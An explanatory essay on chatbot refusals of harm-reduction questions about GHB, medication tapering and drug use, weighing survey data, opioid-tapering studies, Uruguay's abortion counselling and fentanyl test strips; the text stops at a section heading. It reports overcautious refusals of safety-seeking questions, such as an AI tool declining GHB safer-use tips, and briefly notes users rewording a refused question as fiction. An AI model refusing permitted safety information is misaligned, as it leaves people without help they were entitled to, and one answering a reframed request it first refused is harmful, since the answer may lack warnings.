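# When AI refusals withhold harm-reduction information from people who will act anyway

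## What is the problem, and what do the terms mean?

Hundreds of millions of people ask chatbots such as ChatGPT about their health. Some ask about things a doctor would advise against, like quitting a medicine overnight or combining party drugs. Companies train their models to refuse some of these requests. A refusal may keep a person from doing something dangerous, but it may also leave someone who would do it anyway without information that would have made it less dangerous.

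In February 2026, a licensed substance use counsellor who works mainly with gay men described such a refusal in the San Francisco AIDS Foundation's *Why won't AI give safer use tips for GHB?* GHB (gamma-hydroxybutyrate) is a sedative that some people take at parties and before sex, often with methamphetamine. The counsellor asked an AI tool how to use GHB more safely. The tool replied, "Providing information on how to use GHB would be unsafe", and added that the drug was dangerous.

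The counsellor then wrote out the kind of information the tool had withheld: which other drugs make GHB deadlier, how to tell sleep from a dangerous loss of consciousness, when to call an ambulance, and why a heavy daily user who wants to stop should do it under medical supervision. The article also discusses doses. The tool's caution has some basis there, because the dose of GHB that produces the effect people want is close to the dose that makes them pass out, and a wrong figure from a chatbot could kill someone.

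This was one question to one unnamed tool, and other chatbots may well have answered it. Julia Etkin and Vincent Joralemon write in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI* that chatbots "increasingly provide substantive guidance" on mixing substances and managing withdrawal. Only systematic tests of models can show how common the refusal is.

### Three situations

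The problem comes up most obviously with the use of illicit drugs such as GHB. The person may be about to take a drug for the first time, or may have used it for years and want to know whether tonight's combination is more dangerous than last week's.

Stopping a prescribed medicine can be just as dangerous, though it looks more respectable. Someone who has taken an antidepressant or a sleeping pill for years may want to stop. Stopping many such medicines all at once can cause withdrawal symptoms and, with benzodiazepines (the family of sedatives that includes Xanax and Valium), seizures. The usual precaution is to taper, or reduce the dose in steps. A person who asks a chatbot how to taper and is only told to see a doctor might see one, or might stop all at once.

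Other people treat themselves without a clinician, for example with antibiotics left over from an earlier illness or hormones bought online. Many have no clinician to ask. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March 2026. Among those who had used AI for health in the past year, 19% gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment, rising to 38% among users under 30. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) reports a Gallup survey from late 2025 in which 32% of recent users in households earning under $24,000 a year had turned to AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more.

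The advice "please talk to your doctor" is therefore more useful in some of these cases than in others. The person stopping a medicine usually has a prescriber, although the two may disagree about stopping. The person using illicit drugs may have a doctor but be afraid to tell them. The person treating themselves because they cannot afford a visit cannot act on the advice.

### Harm reduction

Harm reduction means lowering the damage done by a risky activity without requiring the person to stop it. The term comes from drug policy. *Understanding the crisis in harm reduction funding in Central and Eastern Europe* quotes a definition that covers both legal and illegal drugs and gives the aim as reducing bad consequences "without necessarily reducing drug consumption". The idea also applies easily outside drug policy, for example to a person who stops a medicine against advice.

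The best-known form of harm reduction is the needle exchange, which gives sterile needles to people who inject drugs. Amsterdam's health authorities set up one of the first in 1984, according to *Accelerating harm reduction interventions to confront the HIV epidemic*. They were trying to control an outbreak of hepatitis B, and an association of drug users called the Junkies' Union was pressing them to act. By September 1982, people who injected drugs already made up 13% of AIDS cases in the United States, and *Are we anywhere near there yet?* (Drucker and Crofts, 2017) names AIDS as the main reason harm reduction emerged as a movement a few years later. Governments that disliked drug use came to think that HIV was the greater danger. The approach started in the Netherlands and Britain and later reached the United States, where it met the objection that it condones drug use, according to *Harm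 reduction workforce, behavioral health, and service delivery in the USA*. Public-health researchers have had decades to test that objection, but people still raise it, now about chatbots as well.

Most people who come to a needle exchange already inject drugs, but anyone can ask a chatbot about GHB, including people who have never taken it.

### Kinds of reply and kinds of harm

The terms for what a chatbot does and what may follow are easiest to explain with an example. Suppose a person who has taken a benzodiazepine every night for years asks a chatbot how to come off it.

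| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A reply that declines to give the information asked for, with or without a referral elsewhere | The chatbot writes that it cannot advise on changing a medicine and suggests a doctor |
| Partial answer | A reply that gives some safety information and withholds the rest | It warns against stopping suddenly and lists the symptoms that need emergency care, but gives no schedule |
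| Over-refusal | Refusing a request that the model could have answered safely | It will not even explain why sudden stopping is dangerous |
| Commission harm | Harm from what a reply says | It gives a schedule that is much too fast; the person follows it and has a seizure |
| Omission harm | Harm from what a reply leaves out and the user needed | It never mentions the danger of sudden stopping; the person stops overnight and has a seizure |
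| Counterfactual harm | The difference between what happened to a person and what would have happened under another reply | After a refusal the person has a seizure; after a warning they would have had a few bad weeks |

The pairings in the table are not strict. A long, friendly answer can cause omission harm if it leaves out the one fact the user needed. A refusal can cause commission harm if it reassures someone who ought to be worried. Over-refusal is a judgement about the request, so it applies whether or not anyone was harmed. If someone is needlessly refused and then calls a good pharmacist, it is still an over-refusal, even though they lost only five minutes.

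Counterfactual harm is the hardest of these to measure, and it determines whether a refusal was a mistake. If the person in the example would have ignored any warning and stopped overnight anyway, the seizure is just as bad, but the refusal made no difference to it. Nobody can check this for a single person, who receives one reply and has one outcome, so researchers can only estimate it across groups.

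The harm from a refusal also depends on the substitute source, meaning whatever the person may consult instead, such as a forum, a friend, a clinician or another model. It could be a careful source, like the counsellor's article on GHB, or a stranger's guess in a group chat. The worse the likely substitute, the more harm a refusal does.

### How many people ask

The newest US polls agree fairly well on how many adults use AI for health. KFF (2026) surveyed 2,480 adults in May 2026 and found that 29% use AI for health information or advice at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. A month later, the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults about eight reasons for using chatbots for health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of all adults use them for at least one of these reasons, and a quarter use them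 to diagnose symptoms.

OpenAI's own figures are worldwide and much larger. *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), which OpenAI published in July, reports that more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT. In January the company had counted more than 230 million, as Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), also from January, adds that over 5% of all messages are about health and that seven in ten health conversations in the United States happen outside clinic hours. That last figure is less striking than it sounds, because OpenAI defines clinic hours as 8am to 5pm, and an even spread of messages around the clock would put more than 60% outside them. Still, most of these conversations take place when the doctor's surgery is shut.

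All of these counts combine every kind of health question, from lab results and walking routines to mixing GHB with alcohol. Neither the pollsters nor OpenAI give a separate number for questions about illicit drugs or stopping a medicine. A few survey results cover related questions. In the Gallup survey, 46% of recent users had asked AI about the side effects of medicines, which often lead people to think about stopping them. Pew found that 18% of adults use chatbots to get health information they are uncomfortable talking about. If only one in a thousand of ChatGPT's weekly health users had a risky question of this kind, that would be 300,000 people a week. That proportion is an illustration, and the real one could be several times higher or lower.

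### Three kinds of user

Whether a refusal helps or hurts depends on who is asking. Some people will act no matter how the AI replies. Some intend to act but would stop if refused. Others are undecided or only curious, but would act if they got an answer.

| Kind of user | If they had never asked | After a refusal | After an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts whatever the reply | Acts | Acts, uninformed | Acts, informed |
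| A refusal would stop them | Acts | Does not act | Acts, informed |
| An answer would tip them | Does not act | Does not act | Acts, informed |

For people in the top row, an accurate answer is almost entirely beneficial. The main worry about them is risk compensation, which means taking more risk because an activity has been made safer. For example, a person who knows the warning signs might take the drug more often. The other two rows are identical in their last two columns, so a company that compared only its own two possible replies could not tell them apart. They differ in the column before those. In the middle row the refusal prevented something already under way, while in the bottom row the answer would have started something new, which most people would blame the chatbot for more.

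The go-ahead share is the fraction of people asking who carry out the risky act after a given kind of reply. In this simple picture, only people in the top row go ahead after a refusal, while people in all three rows go ahead after an answer, so the difference between the two shares is the combined share of the lower two rows. In practice, a good answer can deter someone, as when a person learns that GHB and methamphetamine do not cancel each other out and decides not to combine them. Not acting is also not always the better outcome, since a refusal that stops a person from treating an infection leaves the infection untreated.

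Surveys show that some people are undecided about what to do, at least for ordinary health questions. In the Pew survey, 15% of adults use chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor. The answers affect some people's decisions, since 14% of recent users told Gallup that AI information or advice had led them to skip a visit to a provider in the past 30 days. A skipped visit could be a sensible saving or a missed diagnosis, and the survey data don't show which. The survey is also weak evidence about people who ask about drugs, who may be far more or less settled in their plans.

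The wording of a question is little help in sorting the people who ask it. Etkin and Joralemon want developers to distinguish safety-seeking questions from facilitation-seeking ones, and they give easy examples, with testing a drug for fentanyl in the first group and manufacturing methamphetamine in the second. But this distinction sorts requests rather than people. A man who takes GHB every weekend and someone who has just been offered it for the first time and is wondering about it could both ask the same safety-seeking question, "How do I use GHB more safely?" The counsellor's article addresses both, since it is written for people who use GHB "(or who want to use)" it.

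Most of the disagreement about refusals is about how many of the people asking will act regardless of the answer. Etkin and Joralemon call a blanket refusal "an abdication that drives patients toward less reliable sources", which is a fair description if nearly everyone who asks is going to act anyway. Suppose that out of a hundred people asking about GHB, ninety-five will take it regardless. A refusal then denies ninety-five people a warning to keep five from taking the drug. If only forty will take it regardless and the other sixty would be stopped or never start, refusing looks much better, and better still if the chatbot's answers are sometimes wrong.

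## Do people go ahead without an answer, and whom do they ask instead?

Many people stop medicines, take drugs and treat themselves without professional advice. It is much harder to find out what fraction of people who ask for advice go ahead when they don't get it. Most evidence concerns patients and their doctors, because people have been asking chatbots for only a few years.

### Stopping a psychiatric medicine

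In 2016 a US research team surveyed 250 adults who had taken psychiatric medicines for at least nine months and then tried to stop one or two of them. All had received a diagnosis such as major depression, bipolar disorder or schizophrenia. Only 65% saw a prescriber while they were trying to stop, according to *User Perspectives on Professional Support and Service Use During Psychiatric Medication Discontinuation*, and fewer than half saw a psychotherapist. Among respondents who had a prescriber when they decided to stop, 16% went ahead against the prescriber's advice, and another 27% didn't tell the prescriber, stopped seeing them or found a new one.

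About a sixth of the respondents stopped all at once, and 54% rated their withdrawal symptoms as severe. When asked what had helped, 76% said educating themselves, for example through books and the internet, and 41% said online support groups. Of those working with a prescriber, 45% called the prescriber helpful. Many respondents thought the substitute source was more useful than the official one.

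A larger, newer survey had similar results for antidepressants. *Designing withdrawal support services for antidepressant users* covers 1,276 people from 49 countries, recruited in 2021 and 2022 through 15 online groups for people coming off these drugs. One in three had not asked their prescriber when deciding whether to stop. The main reason, given by 58% of this group, was that they expected the prescriber to be unsupportive.

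Of those who did ask, 56% said their doctor gave them a quick withdrawal schedule, the most common response, and 27% said they got no support or guidance. The doctor's advice was unhelpful for 71%, most often because the recommended reduction was too fast for them. If these patients are right, poor answers were about twice as common as missing ones, and "ask your doctor" sent many of them to someone who knew little about withdrawal. But people whose doctors had helped them stop without trouble had little reason to join an online group, so the survey probably makes doctors look worse than they are.

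In Coe's *Social media group support for antidepressant deprescribing*, thirty members of two such Facebook groups explained why they joined. One British woman had already tried her psychiatrist's plan twice and developed terrible insomnia. Her GP suggested other methods that she didn't trust, so she began a slower taper and kept it from him, "too scared he'd say no". Another member wrote, "I literally owe my life to the Facebook group." Coe also cites White and colleagues' 2021 study of 13 Facebook withdrawal groups, whose members valued the knowledge of people who had been through it themselves.

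This evidence shows that someone who can't get tapering advice from a chatbot can get it from a group of several thousand strangers, some of whom have thought about the subject for years. It doesn't show whether the groups' advice is good. Members who follow it and do badly may leave, and surveys of current members would then miss them.

Stopping is also not always a mistake. In the 2016 survey, 82% of those who stopped completely were satisfied with the decision. *The lived experience of withdrawal from Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitor (SSRI) antidepressants*, an interview study of people coming off the most common type of antidepressant, describes physical symptoms in every participant, but some also reported better physical health and relief from emotional numbness. Some of these people might have been worse off if a refusal had discouraged them from stopping.

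### The people these surveys miss

These surveys can't show that nearly everyone who wants to stop a medicine will stop it, because of how the researchers found their respondents. The 2016 survey admitted only people who had tried to stop, so it excluded anyone who thought about stopping but kept taking the tablets after a doctor discouraged them.

A survey that recruits only people who stopped a medicine without help can't show what share of people go ahead after a doctor refuses to help them. If 1,000 people in one city ask their doctors for help with stopping, all are refused, and 900 stop anyway, the share is 90%. If 10,000 people ask in another city, all are refused, and 900 stop anyway, the share is 9%. But a researcher who advertises for people who stopped without help would find 900 of them in either city, with similar stories about unhelpful doctors.

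Online groups have the same problem, and recruiting more members would not fix it. To estimate the share of people who go ahead, a researcher would have to recruit people when they ask and follow all of them, including those who lose interest. Even then, the estimate would only describe what people did after the replies they happened to get. To learn how many people a refusal had stopped, the researcher would also need a comparable group who got an answer.

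The surveys do show that some people act whatever the reply, as in the top row of the earlier table. They also suggest why chatbots might attract them. Someone who hides a taper from a GP may feel able to describe it to a machine, which would raise the share who go ahead among people who ask chatbots. But typing a question takes little effort, so chatbots must also get questions from many people who are only curious and would never have booked an appointment. No one knows which effect is larger, and the answer probably differs between antidepressants and party drugs.

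### When doctors stop prescribing opioids

Pain patients in the United States provide a better test, because researchers could follow people whose doctors said no. After years of prescribing opioids generously, doctors began cutting back, and the 2016 guideline from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sped this up. Doctors reduced or stopped opioids for many patients who had taken them for years, and some of those patients then treated their pain themselves.

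Coffin, Rowe and colleagues (2020), in *Illicit opioid use following changes in opioids prescribed for chronic non-cancer pain*, examined drug use in the months after a prescription changed among 602 patients of San Francisco's public clinics. Interviewers helped each patient reconstruct their drug use since 2012, using weddings, house moves and news events as memory aids. Other staff, who had not seen the interviews, took the prescription history from medical charts.

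Compared with patients whose prescriptions stayed the same, patients whose opioids had been stopped had 57% higher odds of using heroin more often and 75% higher odds of using non-prescribed painkillers more often. These figures are adjusted for earlier drug use and other differences.

However, only nine of the 374 patients who had never used heroin before the study period started using it, or about 2%. Of the 357 who had never taken opioid painkillers without a prescription, 31 started doing so, or about 9%. These counts include patients who kept their prescriptions, so they don't isolate the effect of stopping one. Still, they suggest that most patients who turned to street opioids had used them before.

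The link between stopping a prescription and heroin use may not be entirely causal, because patients whose doses went up also used heroin more often, with odds 67% higher. It would be odd if both changes drove people to heroin, so perhaps a change in either direction is partly a sign that a patient's pain or drug use is getting worse. The study may also understate the harm, since the researchers could only interview people who were still alive and whom they could find.

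*Chasing the pain relief, not the high* reports interviews with patients with HIV and a history of substance use whose doctors had reduced their opioids. Most of those who bought painkillers illegally were trying to reproduce their old prescription. One man had taken methadone tablets for pain and started buying the same tablets on the street when his doctor kept lowering the dose. He said he bought nothing else. He was treating himself with a medicine that worked and a dose he was used to, but he no longer had a pharmacist to check what was in the tablets.

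Researchers disagree about whether cutting patients' opioid doses leads to more overdoses. The best-known study is by Alicia Agnoli and colleagues, and her university described it in *Is reducing opioids for pain patients linked to higher rates of overdose* (UC Davis Health, 2021). They used insurance claims for 113,618 patients who had been on stable, fairly high doses for at least a year. Patients whose doses were reduced had a 68% higher rate of overdose events and twice the rate of mental health crises compared with patients whose doses held steady. Faster reductions carried more risk. Psychiatric News (2021) reported that the absolute difference was about three to four events per 100 patients per year.

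The "overdose" category in that study also included emergency visits for alcohol intoxication and drug withdrawal. Since withdrawal is an expected result of cutting opioids, some of the 68% may be withdrawal. Doctors may also have cut the doses of patients who were already in trouble. *Long-term Risk of Overdose or Mental Health Crisis After Opioid Dose Tapering* (Fenton, Magnan and colleagues, 2022) reduced this second problem by comparing 19,377 patients with themselves before and after tapering. In the second year after a taper began, the rate of overdose or withdrawal was 57% higher than before the taper, and the rate of mental health crises was 52% higher. This method removes fixed differences between patients, but it can't rule out that something else in their lives changed at the same time.

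Other data point in different directions:

- Among nearly 200,000 patients in *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change*, tapering went with a small absolute rise in overdose or suicide, but abrupt stopping made no significant difference. That is a puzzling result if losing the drug suddenly is what does the harm.
- In British Columbia, *Discontinuation and tapering of prescribed opioids and risk of overdose* found no link between tapering and overdose in people without opioid use disorder. About 70% of its patients had started on lower doses than anyone in Agnoli's study.
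- *Association Between Opioid Dosage Tapering and Opioid Overdose* looked at patients who had only recently reached long-term, higher-dose use. Those who began tapering within three months had fewer overdoses over the following year.

The most plausible reading is that reducing a dose early, or from a low level, is much safer than taking a high dose away from someone who has depended on it for years. The result for abrupt stopping doesn't fit this reading neatly, and there may be no single effect.

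The opioid studies are useful for understanding chatbot refusals, but the comparison is limited. When a doctor ends a prescription, the patient has a strong reason to find the drug elsewhere because their body depends on it. A chatbot's refusal withholds only information, and the person who wanted to try GHB and got no reply isn't in withdrawal. The studies are therefore most relevant to people who already use a drug, who often continue somewhere less safe when the official source refuses them. They are much weaker evidence that undecided people also go ahead.

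### Where else people take questions about drugs

There is now one direct estimate of how many young Americans ask AI about drugs. In April 2026, Triguero Roura and Mauro surveyed 995 people aged 18 to 29 for *Use of Generative AI for Substance-Related Information Among Young Adults* (2026), and 32% had used generative AI for information about substances. Among these users, about half hardly ever did so, 93% had asked about the consequences of use, such as its risks, and 49% had asked about the substance itself, such as its dosage. The respondents came from a paid online panel, which may attract heavier users of AI, and the article does not separate alcohol from illegal drugs.

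Of the 321 people who had used AI for this purpose, 298 had also searched Google for it. So for young adults, a search engine is the most likely substitute. But Google may show an AI-written summary above the results, in which case the person has gone from one model to another.

This makes it seem unlikely that people are left knowing nothing after a refusal, but the survey didn't measure whether they found what they needed or whether they took anything. Respondents rated AI slightly less helpful on substances than in general, with an average of 4.12 out of 5 compared with 4.44. Refusals might explain some of that gap, but so might vague or overcautious answers.

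A search on an illicit drug often leads to sites that people who use drugs have built for each other. Erowid is an online library of articles and personal reports about psychoactive substances. Bluelight is a discussion forum with volunteer moderators. TripSit offers live chat with volunteers and publishes a chart of drug combinations. The material on these sites varies in reliability. Experts can check a combination chart against what pharmacologists know and correct it, but nobody can check a personal report in this way, because its author usually knows only what the dealer said the drug was. People who die from a combination also can't report it, so a reader who finds twenty reports of good experiences may conclude that the combination is safe.

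Wang, Jacques and colleagues (2025) write in *Positioning AI Tools to Support Online Harm Reduction Practice* that online channels often fail people who use drugs because the information is hard to adapt to their situation, hard to reach or coloured by stigma. This was the premise of their study, a workshop with academics, harm reduction practitioners and an online community moderator, so it is more an informed opinion than a measurement. The difficulty of adapting information matters here because a web page can list the dangers of GHB but can't adjust its advice for a reader who has already been drinking.

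People can ask on forums instead, and there seems to be demand for this with prescribed medicines. *Stopping Antidepressants and Anxiolytics as Major Concerns Reported in Online Health Communities* used text mining on an online health forum and found that the main concerns were withdrawal and stopping certain antidepressants. But replies can take a long time, and someone who has already mixed two drugs may not be able to wait.

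### After a chatbot refuses

No published study seems to have tracked what people do after a chatbot refuses them information about drugs or medicines. Some studies look at how people feel about refusals, but there is only a little evidence of what they do next.

The easiest option is to ask the same chatbot again. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) analysed undergraduates' own chat logs. One student asked ChatGPT to answer a job interview question as if it were the applicant, and it replied that it had no personal experiences. The student then asked how to answer the question and got an outline, followed by a sample answer. Another student typed an insult and left when the chatbot couldn't help with two pages of a colouring book. These were limits of ability, not safety refusals, so they may be a poor guide to how people respond when the subject is drugs. But people do reword questions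 about drugs too. Sam Nelson, a California student who died in 2025 after mixing drugs, had gone back to ChatGPT after it first refused him.

Rewording makes it harder to measure what share of people go ahead after a refusal. Suppose a person is refused, adds that the question is for a novel, gets an answer and acts on it. A researcher who looks only at the first reply would count them as refused, although they acted on the model's information. That information may also have lacked warnings, because the model was responding to a request for help with fiction.

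The closest study to this question, *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), is about mental health. It surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for emotional support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. Thirteen of the 32 users had met a refusal, and their reactions varied widely. One man, who lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, was angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to get help, but later thought it "did the right thing" and wished he had listened earlier. Another reaction was switching to Gemini, Google's chatbot. The study shows that both reactions occur, but its sample is too small to show how common they are.

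Larger experiments have measured opinions. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), people rated direct refusals far below full answers, and refusals with an explanation somewhat higher than direct ones. Lower ratings tended to go with less willingness to use the system again. But *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found no significant difference in how people rated an AI system overall, whether it refused often, seldom or never. Only people with a strong dislike of uncertainty clearly preferred the version without refusals. The results may conflict because people dislike a refusal when they judge it on its own but forgive it when the system is otherwise useful. Neither result shows what people do after a refusal, since someone can resent it and still obey, or accept it and still do what they had planned.

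### Does a refusal put people off seeking help later?

A refusal could also do harm later, if it teaches people not to ask. Some of the users Tang and colleagues interviewed talked this way. One man had been chatting about how alcohol affected him more as he got older, and the model replied that it couldn't give medical advice and he should speak to a doctor. He found this infantilising: "I know I can see a doctor. I'm not stupid." After that, he said, the model no longer seemed to be on his side, and he worried about what would happen to the information he had shared. For someone who uses illegal drugs, that worry could easily be a reason to say less next time.

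The professionals in the study mostly supported referring people to human care, although one thought a depressed person might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". Both groups rated examples of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, with 4 as the midpoint. The average rating was 3.49 for the short-term psychological effect and 4.07 for the long-term effect, so they expected a refusal to be slightly harmful at first and to make little difference in the long run. They were judging written examples, most of them drawn from complaints online and in the news, and nobody checked the ratings against what later happened to the people concerned.

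Evidence about doctors is more worrying, but it doesn't separate refusal from other factors. The CDC (2022) guideline on opioids notes an association between tapering and the later termination of care, which could mean that the patient left or that the clinic dropped them. In the San Francisco study, doctors stopped the opioids of 237 patients at least once, and only five of those patients reported starting medication for opioid addiction within a year. Many of the others may not have needed it, so this suggests a possible gap in treatment but doesn't show how large it is.

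Doctors in West Virginia described the same thing from their side in *The DEA would come in and destroy you*, an interview study of opioid prescribers who feared punishment by the authorities. One described patients who lose a legitimate prescription and "show up at my door a year later", by then using heroin and asking for help. This account leaves out patients who never came back, because the doctor had no way of meeting them.

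## Does safer-use information reduce harm, or does it encourage use?

Most harm-reduction programmes hand out supplies such as sterile needles or an antidote, so their results don't show what information does by itself. The closest precedent for a chatbot's answer comes from Uruguay, where in 2004 doctors began explaining the risks of illegal abortion methods to women whose abortions they could not legally perform.

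### Advice before an illegal abortion

Abortion had been a crime in Uruguay since 1938, and hospitals rarely applied the exceptions in the law. Many women had illegal abortions, and some died. By the early 2000s, women in much of Latin America were using misoprostol, a stomach ulcer medicine that also makes the uterus contract. It led to fewer severe complications than other clandestine methods. But *Access to Information on Safe Abortion* (Erdman, 2011) describes women taking it by trial and error, knowing little about the right dose or how to tell whether the abortion was complete.

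Clinicians at Pereira Rossell, the main public maternity hospital in Montevideo, offered these women two visits. At the first, they confirmed the pregnancy and its stage, checked whether the women qualified for a legal abortion, and explained the risks of the illegal methods and how women use misoprostol. They also discussed continuing the pregnancy, without pressing the women either way. They did not prescribe misoprostol or tell them where to get it. At the second visit, they checked for complications and offered contraception.

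Briozzo, Vidiella and colleagues (2006), in *A risk reduction strategy to prevent maternal deaths associated with unsafe abortion*, report that 675 women came to the first visit between March 2004 and June 2005, and 495 to the second. A few (3.5%) decided against an abortion. Most of the others went ahead, all of them with misoprostol in the recommended doses. The clinicians recorded one mild infection and two haemorrhages, neither of which needed a transfusion. That is a very good safety record, but 180 women did not return for the second visit, and any who bled badly at home might have gone to a different hospital.

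The health ministry adopted the counselling for all public facilities in August 2004. Briozzo, Gómez Ponce de León and colleagues (2016), in *Overall and abortion-related maternal mortality rates in Uruguay*, give the national figures for the years that followed:

| Period | Deaths from abortion | Other maternal deaths | Live births |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2005 | 25 | 42 | 251,568 |
| 2006–2010 | 4 | 47 | 237,051 |
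| 2011–2015 | 3 | 34 | 240,768 |

Abortion deaths fell by 84% between the first period and the second, but several things other than the counselling could have caused the fall.

Chance may explain part of the fall in deaths. Nine of the 25 deaths happened in 2001, according to *I wrote the prescription; the patient did the abortion* (EtShalom, 2015), a master's thesis on Montevideo's gynaecologists. The clinicians organised that year, and a programme that starts after an unusually bad year will often look successful even if it has no effect. But chance can't explain the whole fall, because even without 2001 the first period averages four deaths a year, compared with fewer than one a year afterwards.

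Living standards and health care were also improving, as poverty fell and the country introduced universal health coverage in 2007. Total maternal deaths had already dropped from 19 in 2001 to 11 in 2003, before the first woman came for counselling. But general improvements should also have reduced maternal deaths from causes other than abortion, and those rose slightly in the second period. In 2005 the ministry began searching actively for maternal deaths instead of relying on death certificates. Better counting may explain some of the rise, but it can't easily explain a fall in abortion deaths.

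The most serious rival explanation is the spread of misoprostol itself. *Advantages and Disadvantages of Medical Abortion, According to Brazilian Residents* reports that abortion deaths in Brazil fell "without any intervention of health authorities" because more women switched to the drug. Faundes (2006), who also worked on the Uruguayan studies, presented data from the Dominican Republic and the Brazilian city of Goiânia in which complications fell as misoprostol sales rose. Uruguayan women could buy the drug illegally, including from some pharmacies, so deaths might have fallen there even if the doctors had told them nothing.

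The programme's small size is another reason for caution. EtShalom cites an estimate of 33,000 illegal abortions a year before 2004. In its first sixteen months the clinic saw about 500 women a year, under 2% of that estimate. Even if the estimate was six times too high, the clinic saw fewer than one in ten. It could still have prevented a larger share of deaths, because the hospital treated many of the women at greatest risk, and women could pass on what they had learned. Attendance was also growing. But the ministry applied the programme nationwide only after 2010, when most of the fall had already happened.

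The counselling may also have done more than inform women. *Implementation of the risk and harm reduction strategy against unsafe abortion* (Labandera, Gorgoroso and Briozzo, 2016) describes a change in the attitudes of doctors and midwives. A woman who expects sympathy and confidentiality will probably come to hospital sooner when she is bleeding, even if no one has told her about misoprostol.

Most of the published evaluations come from people who ran the programme. Briozzo was also a vice minister by the time UNFPA's *Eliminating Maternal Deaths from Unsafe Abortion in Uruguay* (2011) quoted him saying that Uruguay was the only country in Latin America with no recorded deaths from unsafe abortion. The counselling probably saved some lives, but it is unclear how much of the fall in deaths it caused.

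We also don't know whether it led to more abortions. After Uruguay decriminalised early abortion in 2012, the ministry counted about 450 a month, or 5,400 a year. If the earlier estimate of 33,000 a year were right, the number would have fallen by more than four fifths, which is hard to believe. More likely, the estimate was far too high or many women were still having abortions outside the system. With such an uncertain baseline, researchers could not have detected an increase of 10% or 20%.

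### What women in Peru did with the advice

Clinicians elsewhere copied the Uruguayan model. *Abortion as empowerment* describes its arrival in Argentina, where supporters compared it to handing out clean needles. In Peru, the non-profit INPPARES introduced the model at its largest clinic in Lima in 2006. Researchers there followed individual women, which isn't possible with national death statistics.

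Grossman, Baum and colleagues recruited women at three clinics in 2012 and early 2013 and telephoned them about a month after their counselling (*A harm-reduction model of abortion counseling about misoprostol use in Peru*, 2018). Of the 253 women in the analysis, 9% had continued the pregnancy and 220 had taken misoprostol. Of those 220, 8% reported a problem such as infection, haemorrhage or severe pain, and two spent at least one night in hospital. About one in five had a surgical procedure to finish the abortion, roughly the rate expected from trials of misoprostol alone.

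Although these women had talked to a trained counsellor and could ask questions, 27% used the drug outside the recommended range, mostly by taking too little. Nearly a third had been unsure whether they were taking it correctly. Pharmacies had refused to sell it to about half of the women.

Women could return to the clinic, have a follow-up call or do neither. The results differed a lot between these groups:

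| Follow-up | Women | Reported a complete abortion | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person, with or without a call | 102 | 97% | 1% |
| Telephone only | 75 | 88% | 9% |
| None | 43 | 70% | 28% |

Women chose their own follow-up, so the table doesn't prove that a visit improved the outcome. Nobody in the last group reported a complication or had surgery, but 12 of the 43 were not sure a month later whether the abortion was complete. A clinic can settle that with an ultrasound.

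The study had no comparison group of women who weren't counselled. Its analysis included only 253 (16%) of the 1,574 women the clinics counselled during the study, and women who had a bad experience may have been less willing to take a stranger's call. The study shows that most of the women the researchers reached used the information safely, but not how many of them would have come to harm without it.

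### Testing drugs for fentanyl

A fentanyl test strip provides only information. Fentanyl is an opioid about 50 times stronger than heroin, and dealers often mix it into other drugs. A person dissolves a little of a drug in water, dips the strip and learns within five minutes whether the drug contains fentanyl. Critics say that strips enable drug use, and several US states still class them as drug paraphernalia.

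In *Fentanyl Test Strip Use and Overdose Risk Reduction Behaviors*, Vickers-Smith, Gelberg and colleagues (2025) followed 732 people who used drugs in Kentucky, New York and Ohio for four weeks. Just over half had used a fentanyl test strip in the month before the study began. They then took somewhat more precautions than the others, scoring 7.4 compared with 6.5 on a 15-point scale. For example, they were 26% more likely to ask someone to check on them and 10% more likely to keep naloxone nearby. They were less likely to smoke or snort their drugs instead of injecting them, but that was also true before the study.

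These precautions did not clearly prevent overdoses. The strip users had twice the daily risk of a non-fatal overdose that the others had, largely because they injected more and used more fentanyl and heroin. After adjustment for these and other differences, their risk was 20% higher, but the margin of error ranged from 30% lower to about double.

However, the researchers also adjusted for how many precautions people took and how often they used strips, which makes the result hard to interpret. If strips prevent overdoses, they do it by prompting people to take precautions, and the adjustment removes that benefit from the comparison. The study also missed anyone who died, because it relied on people reporting their own overdoses.

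*Association of fentanyl test strip results and change in drug use behaviors* (2025), a second analysis of the same project, covered 541 people who used at least one strip during the four weeks. The odds of using less of the drug were about four times as high after a positive result. They were about 20 times as high when people were testing illicit benzodiazepines and 10 times as high for stimulants such as cocaine, but only twice as high for opioids.

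This pattern makes sense because someone buying heroin in Ohio in 2023 probably expected fentanyl, and may have wanted it. Someone who thought they had bought a Xanax tablet would not have expected a positive fentanyl strip, and could throw the tablet away without going into opioid withdrawal. The figures depend on what people remembered and chose to report, but they suggest that information changes behaviour most when it is surprising and easy to act on.

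The wider literature has the same gap between evidence on behaviour and evidence on health. Kutscher, Barber Grossi and colleagues (2024), in *Fentanyl test strips for harm reduction*, reviewed 91 articles and found limited research on whether strips change behaviour or prevent overdoses. Maghsoudi, Tanguay and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *Drug checking services for people who use drugs*, a systematic review that also covered services where staff test a sample and explain the result. People often said they would discard a drug or take less of it after an unexpected result, but few studies measured what happened to their health. Clients and staff interviewed for *How do we understand the value of drug checking* disagreed about whether testing prevents overdoses. Some clients also distrusted the strips because they had found that adding too little water could give a false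 result.

### Naloxone and sterile syringes

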